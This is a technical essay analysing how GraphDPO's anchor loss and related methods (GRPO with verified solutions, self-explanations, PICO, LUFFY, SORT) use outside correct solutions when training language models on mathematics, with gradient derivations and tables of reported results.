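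*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the log-ratios are summed over an answer's tokens without dividing by length, the term's gradient is zero on average when the answers come from the current policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also reports this. The term pushes down every answer in proportion to how often the policy writes it, and these pushes cancel because the probabilities must still add up to one. Dividing by T_i, as GraphDPO does, makes the cancellation incomplete. The average gradient is then that of the expected value of 1/T, so the term should push the policy slightly towards longer answers, but still not towards the reference policy. GraphDPO also samples at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the cancellation inexact too, because likely tokens appear more often than under the policy itself.

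A gradient that averages to zero can still harm training by adding noise. Shah and colleagues trained two models on MATH with this kind of term in the loss, using a different algorithm. They expected results similar to training with no penalty, but training became unstable at two of four penalty strengths for Qwen2.5-7B and at three of four for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training was stable when they subtracted the same log-ratio from the reward, which gives the correct gradient on average. In GraphDPO the weight falls to zero, which should limit any harm.

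This matters because GraphDPO, like training on preference pairs, sets no finite target for the gap between scores. Liu and colleagues prove that if ℓ_i is at most ε, the score of answer i must exceed the score of every answer in its dominated set by at least −log(e^ε − 1). This minimum gap is 2.25 for a loss of 0.1 and 4.6 for a loss of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. They rely on the KL term to keep the scores finite, but it probably doesn't.

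In practice, the value of β may affect the size of the gaps more. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5 on APPS, 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.002 on MATH. With these values, a score gap of 2.25 requires the log-ratios of two answers to differ by 4.5 on APPS, 45 on GSM8K and more than 1,100 on MATH, so the losses on MATH probably stayed close to their starting values throughout training.

### The anchor weight over time

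The anchor weight λ decreases during training. Liu and colleagues recommend starting between K/4 and K/3 (2 to 2.67 for K = 8 rollouts) and ending at 1. On GSM8K, they lowered it linearly from 2.5 to 1.0. They want the anchor to steady the policy early on, when few rollouts may be correct. Later, the graph contains many correct rollouts, so the verified solution should count no more than any other answer.

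They explain the starting value by comparing gradient sizes. The graph loss combines contributions from many answers, while the anchor loss comes from only one. They argue that for the anchor to contribute about as much as one group of answers, its weight should be close to the expected number of dominated groups, which are groups with at least one other group above them. They say this number grows with K.

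This reasoning doesn't fit a right-or-wrong check. GSM8K and MATH have only two classes, correct and incorrect, so there is at most one dominated group whether K is 2 or 64. By this argument, the weight should start at about 1. APPS allows up to 11 classes, but 82.2 per cent of the 400 sampled problems had at most two, and so at most one dominated group.

Under a right-or-wrong check, the number of correct rollouts grows with K, and each correct rollout has its own loss as long as some other rollout is wrong. If λ is meant to stop a single verified solution from being outnumbered, it makes sense to increase λ with the number of correct rollouts. That would be a better argument for a weight proportional to K, but it doesn't fit the total-loss equation, because L_graph is already an average and doesn't tend to grow with K.

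The rule also gives odd results for small groups. With K = 2, the starting weight is between 0.5 and 0.67, so it would have to rise to reach 1. Liu and colleagues set the starting weight to 2.5 for GSM8K without linking it to K. In their trials on that dataset with eight rollouts, values from 2.0 to 2.5 also worked best, which supports the recommended range better than the argument about groups does.

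### The equation and the code

The paper includes a code listing for the loss, and it does not match the total-loss equation. Leaving out the KL term, the equation gives the following for the APPS example:

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ + ℓ₅) / 5 + λ · L_anchor.

The code puts the verified solution in the same list as the rollouts, gives it weight λ and gives each rollout weight 1. It then takes one weighted average:

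(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ + ℓ₅ + λ · L_anchor) / (5 + λ).

In general, the 5 is replaced by m, the number of rollouts with something below them in the graph. The equation averages the rollouts' losses and then adds the anchor loss in full, so a larger λ doesn't change the weight on the rollouts. In the code, λ also appears in the denominator, so a larger λ reduces the weight on every rollout.

Liu and colleagues' explanation of the schedule fits the code better than it fits the equation. They say a final weight of 1 gives the anchor equal weight with other responses. This is true of the weighted average in the code, but in the equation a weight of 1 makes the anchor count as much as all the rollouts with a loss combined. They also state that the code listing is the loss used in all experiments, so their results are evidence about the weighted average.

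The paper's main text and the code also differ in how they treat a verified solution that doesn't get full marks. In the main text, the verified solution appears only in the anchor loss, never in the graph loss. The code treats it like any other member of the group and places it by its grade. If the reference program g passed 90 per cent of the tests, the code would place it below y₁ and y₂ and include it in their dominated sets, and training would push both of them above it. With a right-or-wrong check, a reference solution that failed would be in the lowest class, with no loss of its own, and every correct rollout would have an arrow to it.

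## How does the anchor change the learning signal?

The anchor loss affects training only through its gradient, which determines how hard an update pushes each answer's score up or down. Let n be the number of answers ranked below the verified solution g. For any answer i in this comparison, let

q_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_g) + Σ e^(s_j)), summing over the n answers below g.

This is the probability that the hypothetical judge described earlier picks answer i as the best. Differentiating the anchor loss gives

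∂L_anchor/∂s_g = −(1 − q_g) and ∂L_anchor/∂s_j = q_j.

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the anchor's score with strength 1 − q_g and lowers the score of each answer below it with strength q_j. The probabilities add up to one, so the strength of the increase equals the sum of the strengths of the decreases.

At the start of training, every score is zero, so every q is 1/(n + 1). The anchor then gets an upward push of n/(n + 1), and each wrong answer gets a downward push of 1/(n + 1). With one wrong answer, both pushes are one half, as in a DPO pair. With eight wrong answers, the push on the anchor is 0.89 and the push on each wrong answer is 0.11.

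In terms of the model's parameters, the update direction is

β · [(1 − q_g) ∇log π(g|x) − Σ q_j ∇log π(y_j|x)].

Imitation training on g would use ∇log π(g|x) alone, with a constant weight of 1. Training with an anchor ranked above eight wrong answers therefore starts out close to imitation, apart from the factor β, but the weight on this gradient shrinks as g's score increases relative to theirs.

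The number of wrong answers also affects the learning signal on text they share with the anchor. Suppose T and C begin with the same words. In the pair (T, C), the upward and downward pushes on those words are both 1/2, so they cancel. If the group also includes D, T is pushed up by 2/3 and C down by 1/3, so the shared opening gets a net upward push of 1/3. The pushes cancel again if D also begins that way. Training on a group of varied wrong answers should therefore do less damage to the correct steps in any one of them than training on a single pair.

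### Which wrong answers take the push

Once the scores differ, the downward push shifts towards the wrong answers with the highest scores. The table shows this for three groups, each with an anchor and eight wrong answers. The scores are invented, and the pushes are calculated from them using the formula.

| Anchor's score | Score of one wrong answer | Score of the other seven | Push up on the anchor | Push down on the one | Push down on each of the seven |
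|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

In the last row, one wrong answer receives about half of the downward push. Liu and colleagues say this weighting reduces noise, because low-scoring answers get exponentially less weight. That helps only when the mislabelled answers have low scores. If the verifier wrongly rejects a good answer that the policy has come to favour, that answer gets the largest push down.

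Because scores measure change from the reference policy, a mistake that the model made constantly before training and still makes has a score near zero. The formula gives it no extra weight, but it appears in more groups because the rollouts come from the current policy. Each time it appears, training makes it less likely.

β determines how far the push shifts toward higher-scoring wrong answers. When the log-ratios of two wrong answers differ by 10, the β that Liu and colleagues used on APPS gives the higher-scoring answer about 150 times the push of the other. The ratio is 1.6 with the β they used on GSM8K and only 1.02 with the one they used on MATH.

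### How often a prompt teaches anything

Suppose the verifier only marks answers right or wrong, and each of K rollouts is right with probability p, independently of the others. Without an anchor, a group gives a signal if it contains both a right and a wrong answer, which happens with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, derive this formula for GRPO, and it holds for the preference graph too. With an anchor, a single wrong rollout is enough, so the probability rises to

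1 − p^K.

The difference, (1 − p)^K, is the probability of an all-wrong group.

| Chance that a rollout is right | K | Informative without an anchor | Informative with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.57 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The anchor makes the most difference on hard prompts with few rollouts. It adds almost nothing at p = 0.5 and K = 8. The same is true at p = 0.9 for either group size, because nearly all the uninformative groups there contain only correct rollouts.

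Sampling more rollouts is a poor substitute for an anchor on very hard prompts. Li and colleagues calculate that when each rollout has a probability p = 0.01 of being correct, it takes about 100 rollouts on average to get both a correct and a wrong answer, and 229 to have a 90 per cent chance of getting both. An anchor supplies the correct answer, so only one wrong rollout is needed, and at p = 0.01 the first rollout is wrong 99 per cent of the time.

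Anchors can still be useful once a model answers half its prompts correctly, although the table may suggest otherwise. Real prompts differ in difficulty, and an average hides this. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, proves that the informative share without an anchor is a strictly concave function of p. A mixture of easy and hard prompts therefore gives fewer informative groups than a uniform set with the same average accuracy.

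Suppose the policy solves 80 per cent of prompts with probability 0.95 and the other 20 per cent with probability 0.05, for an average accuracy of 77 per cent. If every prompt had a success probability of 0.77, about 8 in a million groups of eight would be all wrong, but in this mixture 13 per cent are. Sha and colleagues put the informative share at 0.337 for both success rates, so about a third of the groups give a signal without anchors. Anchors raise that to 47 per cent, and the whole gain comes from the hard prompts.

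Measurements show the same persistence. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per prompt. The share of all-wrong groups peaked near 95 per cent during the first 70 iterations. After iteration 600, it was still about 20 per cent, while the share of all-correct groups had risen to 40 per cent. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked 64,000 prompts at eight rollouts per step and also found many for which the model, especially a weak one, sampled no correct answers for a long stretch of training.

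At the early peak in Li and colleagues' run, anchors would have supplied nearly all of the training signal, so training would mostly have pushed the policy towards solutions it had not written. Late in the run, anchors would have made another fifth of the prompts informative, but added no signal on the 40 per cent that the policy already solved every time.

All-correct groups can be the larger problem. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and found that only about 20 per cent of prompts gave a signal, as they report in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They skip prompts that the policy has recently solved on every attempt, since these usually stay solved. *EchoRL* (2026) instead trains on all-correct groups. It finds the reasoning step at which the policy was least certain in any of the correct rollouts, and trains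 the policy to imitate that rollout up to and including that step.

### The anchor weight in a mixed group

The anchor also affects prompts that already give a signal. In a group with three right and five wrong rollouts, all with equal scores, each right rollout is above the five wrong ones, so its own loss pushes it up by 5/6. The anchor's loss pushes the anchor up by 5/6 too. The weights determine how much each push counts, so the mismatch between GraphDPO's equation and its code matters here. The shares below are calculated from the two formulas and do not come from the paper.

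With λ = 2.5, the equation gives each right rollout a weight of 1/3 and the anchor a weight of 2.5, so the anchor's share of the upward push is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71 per cent. The code instead divides every weight by 3 + 2.5, which gives the anchor a share of 2.5 / 5.5, or about 45 per cent, and each right rollout about 18 per cent.

With c correct rollouts and at least one wrong one, the anchor's share is λ / (c + λ) under the code. Under the equation, it is λ / (1 + λ) for any c ≥ 1.

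| Right rollouts out of eight | Equation, λ = 2.5 | Code, λ = 2.5 | Equation, λ = 1 | Code, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 71% | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 | 71% | 26% | 50% | 13% |

In the equation, the anchor's share is the same whether the policy solved the problem once or seven times. The code instead makes that share fall as the policy improves, even if λ stays fixed. The planned reduction of λ from 2.5 to 1 lowers it further.

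In an all-wrong group, only the anchor has a loss. The code multiplies that loss by λ and then divides it by λ, so any positive λ gives the same result. Under the equation, the loss would instead be 2.5 times as strong at the start of training as at the end. Liu and colleagues justify a high initial weight by the shortage of correct rollouts early on, but in their code the weight has no effect on prompts with no correct rollouts. In groups that have some, it only determines how the upward push is divided between the anchor and the correct rollouts.

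In a group with three correct rollouts, raising the starting weight from 2.0 to 2.5 increases the anchor's share under the code only from 40 to 45 per cent. This may be one reason why the starting weight matters so little in the GSM8K trials, where accuracy varied by less than 0.2 per cent across that range.

The code averages the loss only over prompts that have one, so adding anchors also reduces the weight of each mixed group. Suppose a batch of 32 prompts contains 16 mixed groups, 8 all-wrong groups and 8 all-correct ones. Without anchors, each mixed group has a weight of 1/16 in the average. With anchors, the all-wrong groups also have a loss, so each mixed or all-wrong group has a weight of 1/24, which is a third less than each mixed group had before.

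### The same solution in a GRPO group

GRPO has no separate anchor loss, but a verified solution can provide a learning signal when all eight answers in a group are wrong and every advantage is therefore zero. Replacing one failure with the verified solution raises the mean reward to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33, which gives the solution an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven remaining failures about −0.38.

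These values come from normalising the rewards with the population standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do. Using the sample standard deviation, as Sha and colleagues do, gives +2.47 and −0.35. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines one outside solution with seven rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.875 and −0.125 if all seven rollouts fail.

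Those last figures match the pushes from the anchor loss when seven wrong answers have the same score as the anchor: 7/8 up for the anchor and 1/8 down for each wrong answer. The pushes sum to zero in both methods, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for GRPO's advantages. So at the start of training the two methods push the same answers in the same proportions, leaving aside β, any adjustment for length and the importance ratio described below.

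The two methods diverge as training continues. GRPO's advantages depend only on the rewards, so the solution's advantage stays at +2.65 as long as the other seven answers fail, however likely the policy has become to write the solution. With the anchor, the upward push on the solution shrinks as its score rises above the others, and the downward push concentrates on the wrong answers with the highest scores.

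Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO's push on a single correct answer grow with the group size. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) shows that the advantage of a rare correct answer scales as √((1 − p)/p), where p can stand for the share of correct answers in the group. This gives 2.65 for one correct answer in 8 and 7.9 for one in 64. The push on an anchor can't exceed 1 before β and λ are applied, however many wrong answers lie below it.

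The size of an update depends on more than the advantage. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the squared size of a group's GRPO gradient is the product of two factors. One is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which is 0.11 for one right answer in eight and 0.25 for four. The other is the squared distance between the average gradient directions of the right and wrong answers. A textbook solution written in an unfamiliar style may have a gradient direction far from those of the rollouts, so it could produce a larger update than a correct rollout with the same advantage.

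### The importance ratio

GRPO usually multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The ratio corrects for slightly stale data, because the rollouts come from a snapshot of the policy and the policy changes as it trains on them. The ratio stays near 1 for most tokens, and the algorithm clips it to limit the effect of larger deviations.

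For a verified solution, the denominator should be the probability that its author would have written each token. This probability isn't recorded when the author is a person. When the author is a stronger model, the developer may not have access to it, and the two models may split the same text into different tokens. Yan and colleagues mention the tokenization problem and set the denominator to 1. They also drop clipping for the verified solution because it would act unevenly on a ratio that can never exceed 1.

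With the denominator set to 1, the ratio is the policy's probability for the token. The gradient of that probability is π ∇log π, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight on ∇log π that a near-certain token gets. Training then mainly reinforces the parts of the solution that the policy was already likely to generate. Yan and colleagues observed this in training, along with a rapid loss of variety in the rollouts, and changed the weighting to favour unlikely tokens.

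Knowing the author's probabilities would not remove the difficulty. *ExGRPO* (2025), a method that reuses a policy's own earlier answers, shows that weighting whole answers by their exact ratios gives an unbiased gradient, but that its variance needs to be controlled. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. Over 200 tokens, a ratio of 0.9 at every token gives a product below one billionth, while 1.1 gives about 190 million.

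GraphDPO's anchor loss has no importance ratio. Like DPO, it compares the scores of given texts regardless of their source, so every token of the solution gets the same weight on ∇log π, including tokens to which the policy assigns very low probability. But without the ratio, the update no longer estimates the gradient of the policy's expected reward.

### The ranking among the rollouts

An anchor adds comparisons between itself and the rollouts. It never changes the order of the rollouts, but it can change whether an intermediate answer is pushed up or down. In the APPS example with eight programs, y₃ passes 60 per cent of the tests. Its own loss pushes it up because it beats three failing programs, and the losses of y₁ and y₂ push it down. With equal scores and no anchor, the net push on y₃ is +0.09.

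A verified program g adds another downward push. With λ = 2.5, the net push on y₃ falls to +0.01 under the code and to −0.26 under the equation. The equation would therefore lower the score of a program that passes most of its tests, though it would lower the failing programs' scores by more. The gap between y₃ and a failing program still widens, at the same rate as before under the equation and at two thirds of that rate under the code.

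With a right-or-wrong check, an all-wrong group has no internal ranking to preserve. When C and D have equal scores, the anchor pushes both down equally hard, even though C makes only one slip in a sound method. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, try to supply the missing ranking without an outside solution. They observed that hard prompts often stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. Wrong rollouts from prompts that the policy later solved showed more uncertainty near the beginning than those from prompts that stayed unsolved.

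Zhu and colleagues' method, NAPO, measures how much of an answer's uncertainty falls in its first fifth. When every answer in a group is wrong, NAPO gives larger penalties to the answers with more early uncertainty, on the theory that the policy is easier to redirect there. They report that it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME.

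The evidence for NAPO's ranking of failures is indirect. Each wrong rollout took its label from its prompt, so the analysis distinguishes prompts that were close to being solved from those that were not. NAPO uses the same measure to rank several failures on one prompt, but those failures share a label, so the labels can't show which was closest to a correct solution.

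## Why can a correct solution be a poor anchor?

An anchor puts a correct answer into a group where every rollout failed, but that answer is off-policy, meaning the policy didn't generate it, and the policy might never have done so. On the fraction problem, the policy may tend to open with "To simplify this fraction, we need to", while the textbook solution T opens with a line of notation about divisors. Small differences in per-token probability compound over a whole solution. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 0.7, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. At 0.95 per token, which a policy might well give its own rollouts, the probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

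Practitioners were wary of such text early on. In *ChatGLM-Math*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They sampled both solutions from the model itself and called this "critically important". Their experiments vary the source of the problems but never the author of the chosen solution, so the claim rests on experience, not a reported test. Sampling both solutions from the model also requires at least one correct rollout, which excludes prompts the model fails on every attempt, where an anchor would help most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives the opposite warning, that the DPO loss has no explicit signal to raise the probability of a good answer missing from the comparisons.

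### The first-order argument

According to *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a useful positive example must be likely under the current policy, and its reasoning must make the right final answer more likely than the policy's usual reasoning does. T meets the second condition but may be unlikely under the current policy.

Their case for requiring likelihood starts from J, the policy's expected reward, which is its average chance of answering correctly. Consider one training step on an example e, with learning rate α and a positive weight w. Leaving out a factor for how often each prompt occurs, J changes by approximately

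ΔJ ≈ α w [π(e) ‖∇log π(e)‖² + Σ π(c) ∇log π(e) · ∇log π(c)],

where the sum runs over all other correct answers c, to this prompt or any other. The term before the sum is the direct gain from writing e more often, and it is proportional to π(e). The sum is the side effect of the same update on every other correct answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that the gradients of dissimilar texts are nearly orthogonal, because they lie in a space with up to billions of dimensions, so the sum is negligible. That leaves only the direct gain, which is close to nothing for a text with a probability of 10⁻³¹.

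But training generalises through the sum. If the sum were always negligible, training on one problem could hardly improve the answer to another, and tests on new problems would show no gain.

Zhou and colleagues support the assumption with a lemma about a simplified policy, in which the gradients of the answers' raw scores are orthogonal and equally large. For two answers e and c, the product of gradients in the sum is C(S − π(e) − π(c)), where C is a constant and S is the sum of all squared probabilities. This formula rises as π(e) falls, but they conclude that the product falls.

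It also does not make the sum negligible. Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer half the time, spreads 1 per cent of its probability over many correct answers, and gives every other text a tiny probability. S is then about 0.25. The sum is about 0.0025C however improbable e is, while the direct gain is about 1.25C times π(e). The sum is positive because raising e's probability mainly takes probability from the common wrong answer, and some of it goes to the correct ones.

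The argument also covers only a single step. Supervised fine-tuning, the imitation training described earlier, raises log π(e) by about α‖∇log π(e)‖² per step, with no factor of π(e). Suppose each step adds 1 to the log-probability of a solution that starts at 10⁻³¹. The policy would write it about once in 90,000 attempts after 60 steps, but about one time in four after 70. Training on an improbable solution can therefore produce almost no improvement for many steps and then improve the policy rapidly. The same applies to the anchor loss, whose gradient with respect to log π(g) also has no factor of π(g).

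Experiments show that models trained on such text don't always learn what the developer intended. Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell for all three, from 17.8 to 8.2 for Llama-3.2-3B, from 37.8 to 23.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 65.8 to 41.5 for Qwen3-4B. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, adding plain imitation of verified solutions only for prompts where all the model's attempts were wrong. This more limited use did better, raising the mathematics average from 41.1 with GRPO alone to 42.2, but it lowered the average on two broader tests of science and general knowledge from 47.4 to 45.5.

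### Expert solutions against self-explanations

Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the expert solution with a self-explanation. They show the model the problem and the correct final answer, and ask it to explain how to reach that answer. They then train on this explanation as if the model had written it from the problem alone. The explanation tends to be much more likely under the policy than an expert solution, because the prompt differs from the usual one by only a few tokens.

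They compared the two as the chosen answer in DPO, with the model's own answer as the rejected one. In the offline version, the initial policy writes all the sampled texts before training. In the online version, the current policy regenerates them periodically. The table gives the percentage of problems that each trained model solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Model and test | Offline: self-explanation | Offline: expert | Online: self-explanation | Online: expert |
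|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Self-explanations did better than expert solutions in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 7 to 11 points. Expert solutions did better on MATH with Llama in the online version, although the paper's caption says self-explanations won consistently. Training online raised every result for expert solutions, by 5.6 to 14.9 points. An expert solution stays the same throughout training, so fresh rejected answers probably account for much of that gain. How closely the rejected answers match the current policy seems to matter too.

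With expert solutions, offline training often reached a very low loss without much gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues explain that an expert solution starts at such a low probability that a minor increase is enough to make the loss low. As with SPIN, a wide margin does not make the chosen answer likely. Suppose β is 0.1, an expert solution's probability rises from e⁻²⁰⁰ to e⁻¹⁸⁵, and the rejected answer's falls from e⁻⁵⁰ to e⁻⁶⁵. The loss is then only 0.05, yet the policy would still almost never write the solution. The same e¹⁵-fold increase would raise a self-explanation's probability from e⁻²⁰ to e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150. Much of the margin can also come from making the rejected answer less likely, since *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the rejected answer's term can dominate the update.

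Zhou and colleagues extend GRPO with an imitation term on the self-explanation, weighted at 0.04, and call the result ExP-GRPO. They compare it with plain GRPO and with GRPO combined with supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH test set, where level 5 is the hardest. The trained models had four attempts per problem, and the untrained model had 128.

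| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 128 attempts | 97% | 93% | 80% | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 91% | 84% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO and expert solutions | 95% | 89% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| ExP-GRPO | 96% | 91% | 86% | 76% | 23% |

About four fifths of the extra problems that the model solved with either kind of solution were at levels 4 and 5. Across six models with one to eight billion parameters, adding expert solutions to GRPO raised accuracy on MATH by 1.0 to 11.6 points, and using self-explanations instead raised it by a further 3.4 to 10.7 points. Expert solutions therefore helped, but less than self-explanations did, which fits the view that models learn inefficiently from improbable text.

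However, the baselines in these experiments look low. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 44.4 per cent of MATH after GRPO, and the figures by level suggest that this total also allows four attempts per problem. Duc and colleagues measured 44.7 per cent on a 500-problem version of the test for the same model without further training, using single attempts. ExPO's prompts or answer checking may therefore understate what the models could already do, and some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts.

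### Learning the style instead of the solution

A low loss can also come from the model learning the anchors' style rather than the mathematics. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have an anchor written by the same textbook author, who is terse and always starts with a formula, while the rollouts are chatty. Learning that 64 ÷ 16 is 4 lowers the loss on a handful of prompts, while making terse, formula-first text more likely lowers it on all 1,000. Because the training algorithm compares only whole texts, it has no information that T was ranked first for its correctness and not its style.

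Factual question answering provides direct evidence of this. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first trained a model on documents containing new facts, then ran DPO with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. In about two thirds of the pairs, the rejected answer agreed with the reference on the facts, so the two differed only in length, format or wording. Standard DPO did not improve accuracy on these data.

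Their analysis treats the margin of each pair as the sum of a factual part and a style part that is roughly the same in every pair. To cancel the style part, a judge model finds the pairs in which both answers are correct, and training reverses the preference on them. If a share p of the pairs differs factually, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, that weight is 2/3, and the total push on style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. Accuracy improved, although the reference answers used as chosen responses stayed the same.

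Standard DPO training both rewarded style and pushed down correct answers, and either could have caused its failure here. Ranking an anchor only above rollouts that the verifier rejects avoids pushing down correct answers, but every remaining comparison still pairs the anchor's style with the policy's. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that dropping the style-only pairs cannot remove the style signal from the others. Their correction cannot help here either, because p is 1 and there are no pairs to reverse. In mathematics, the equivalent correction would rank some correct rollouts above equally correct anchors.

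The policy is less likely to learn the anchor's style instead of correctness when a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, because the policy wrote both solutions in some of the comparisons. When every rollout is wrong, every comparison includes the anchor. Weak policies produce more of these groups on hard prompts, so that is where they should be most likely to learn the style shortcut.

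*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) reports a related shortcut in imitating fictional characters, where DPO separated chosen from rejected answers by their reasoning text instead of their dialogue. The researchers gave both answers the same reasoning to remedy this.

For mathematical anchors, the shortcut is still an inference. It fits Zhou and colleagues' loss curves on MATH, where the loss with expert solutions fell quickly while accuracy barely moved. The expert solutions can also differ sharply in style from the model's text. For 9!/8!, the expert wrote a single line of algebra, while the self-explanation defined factorials before simplifying. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the trained model had become terser, and the low starting probability of expert text could produce the same curves.

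### Correct answers in the policy's own words

Self-explanations reduce both the likelihood gap and the style gap, but they may still contain faulty reasoning because the model knows the answer in advance. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a box holds six cards: three black on both sides, two red on both sides and one with a side of each colour. The question is how likely the other side of a card is to be red if the visible side is red. The model's ordinary attempt gave 1. Its self-explanation gave the correct answer, 4/5, but stated that the box contains only six sides, when six cards have twelve. This explanation would pass a final-answer check, as rollout B does.

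Zhou and colleagues prove that, on average, self-explanations lead to the right answer at least as often as ordinary reasoning does. Suppose a model uses one line of reasoning 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, and that the first has a 10 per cent chance of success and the second a 90 per cent chance. Its overall success rate is 18 per cent. If the model were shown the answer and used Bayes' rule to choose between the two, it would pick each half the time and its success rate would be 50 per cent. The proof assumes that a model shown the answer chooses this way, but a real model might instead write its usual faulty steps and attach the given answer at the end.

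*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside information beyond the verifier's verdict. The method shows the policy its own earlier attempt, samples eight new answers and trains on the results along with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 59.8 for GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and 61.1 with sixteen. But the policy has to find the correction itself. It might repair the single slip in C, but probably not the meaningless subtraction in D. The method also favours prompts with moderate pass rates, so it does little for those on which every rollout fails.

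PICO, a method from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, uses the expert solution to steer the policy's own writing. It acts only when all eight rollouts fail:

1. A teacher model reads the problem and the expert solution, while the policy sees only the problem. Both see the new answer as it is written.
2. For each next token, PICO lists the teacher's most likely candidates and the policy's, and keeps the tokens that appear on both lists.
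3. It lengthens the teacher's list until the shared tokens hold a set minimum of the policy's probability. If they never do, the policy chooses alone.
4. It samples from the shared tokens in the policy's own proportions.
5. If the finished answer passes the verifier, it replaces one of the failed rollouts, and a GRPO-type update follows.

Suppose the policy has reached "64 ÷ 16 =" and gives 5 a probability of 0.6, 4 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.1. The teacher's top candidate is 4. If the candidates PICO keeps must have a total policy probability of at least 0.2, it keeps only 4 and gets the correct answer. If the minimum is 0.5, PICO must also keep the teacher's next candidate. If that is 5, PICO chooses 4 one time in three and 5 otherwise. A higher minimum keeps the text closer to what the policy would write, but more of the answers will fail the verifier.

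With joint decoding, the probability with which PICO sampled each token is also known. This probability is the denominator of the importance ratio, and it is missing for a textbook solution. In the example where only 4 survives, the ratio starts at 0.3 divided by 1.

The procedure found a verified answer for up to 80 per cent of all-wrong groups. One of Wang and colleagues' comparisons is probably the cleanest test of the off-policy problem. With Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy, GRPO averaged 32.7 on four mathematics benchmarks. Adding answers that the teacher wrote alone, with the same expert solution in view, raised the average to 33.8, while adding jointly decoded answers instead raised it to 37.2. The teacher alone probably passed the verifier at least as often, so a shortage of correct answers is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether low probability or foreign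 style caused the gap, because joint decoding changes both.

### Reweighting an outside solution

Other methods keep the outside solution as written and change the weight each token gets in training. LUFFY (Yan et al.) shifts weight towards improbable tokens by replacing the importance ratio π with π/(π + 0.1). The weight on each token's ∇log π then becomes 0.1π/(π + 0.1)², which is highest for tokens with a probability of 0.1.

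SORT, Duc and colleagues' method, is meant to distinguish the tokens that express the reasoning from routine algebra and wording. It runs GRPO as usual and stores each prompt whose sampled answers are all wrong, along with its verified solution. Once it has stored enough prompts, the current model extracts a short plan from each solution. The model then computes each solution token's probability without the plan, p, and with it, p_plan, and the token is weighted by √(p·p_plan) in an imitation loss. A token that becomes much more likely with the plan probably expresses a decision that the policy was missing. In one example, these tokens included the start of a new case and the rejection of an invalid value.

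The table shows the weights given by these formulas. They can be compared within a column but not between columns, because each method has its own overall scale.

| Token's probability | With the plan | Imitation or anchor loss | Unmodified ratio | LUFFY | SORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
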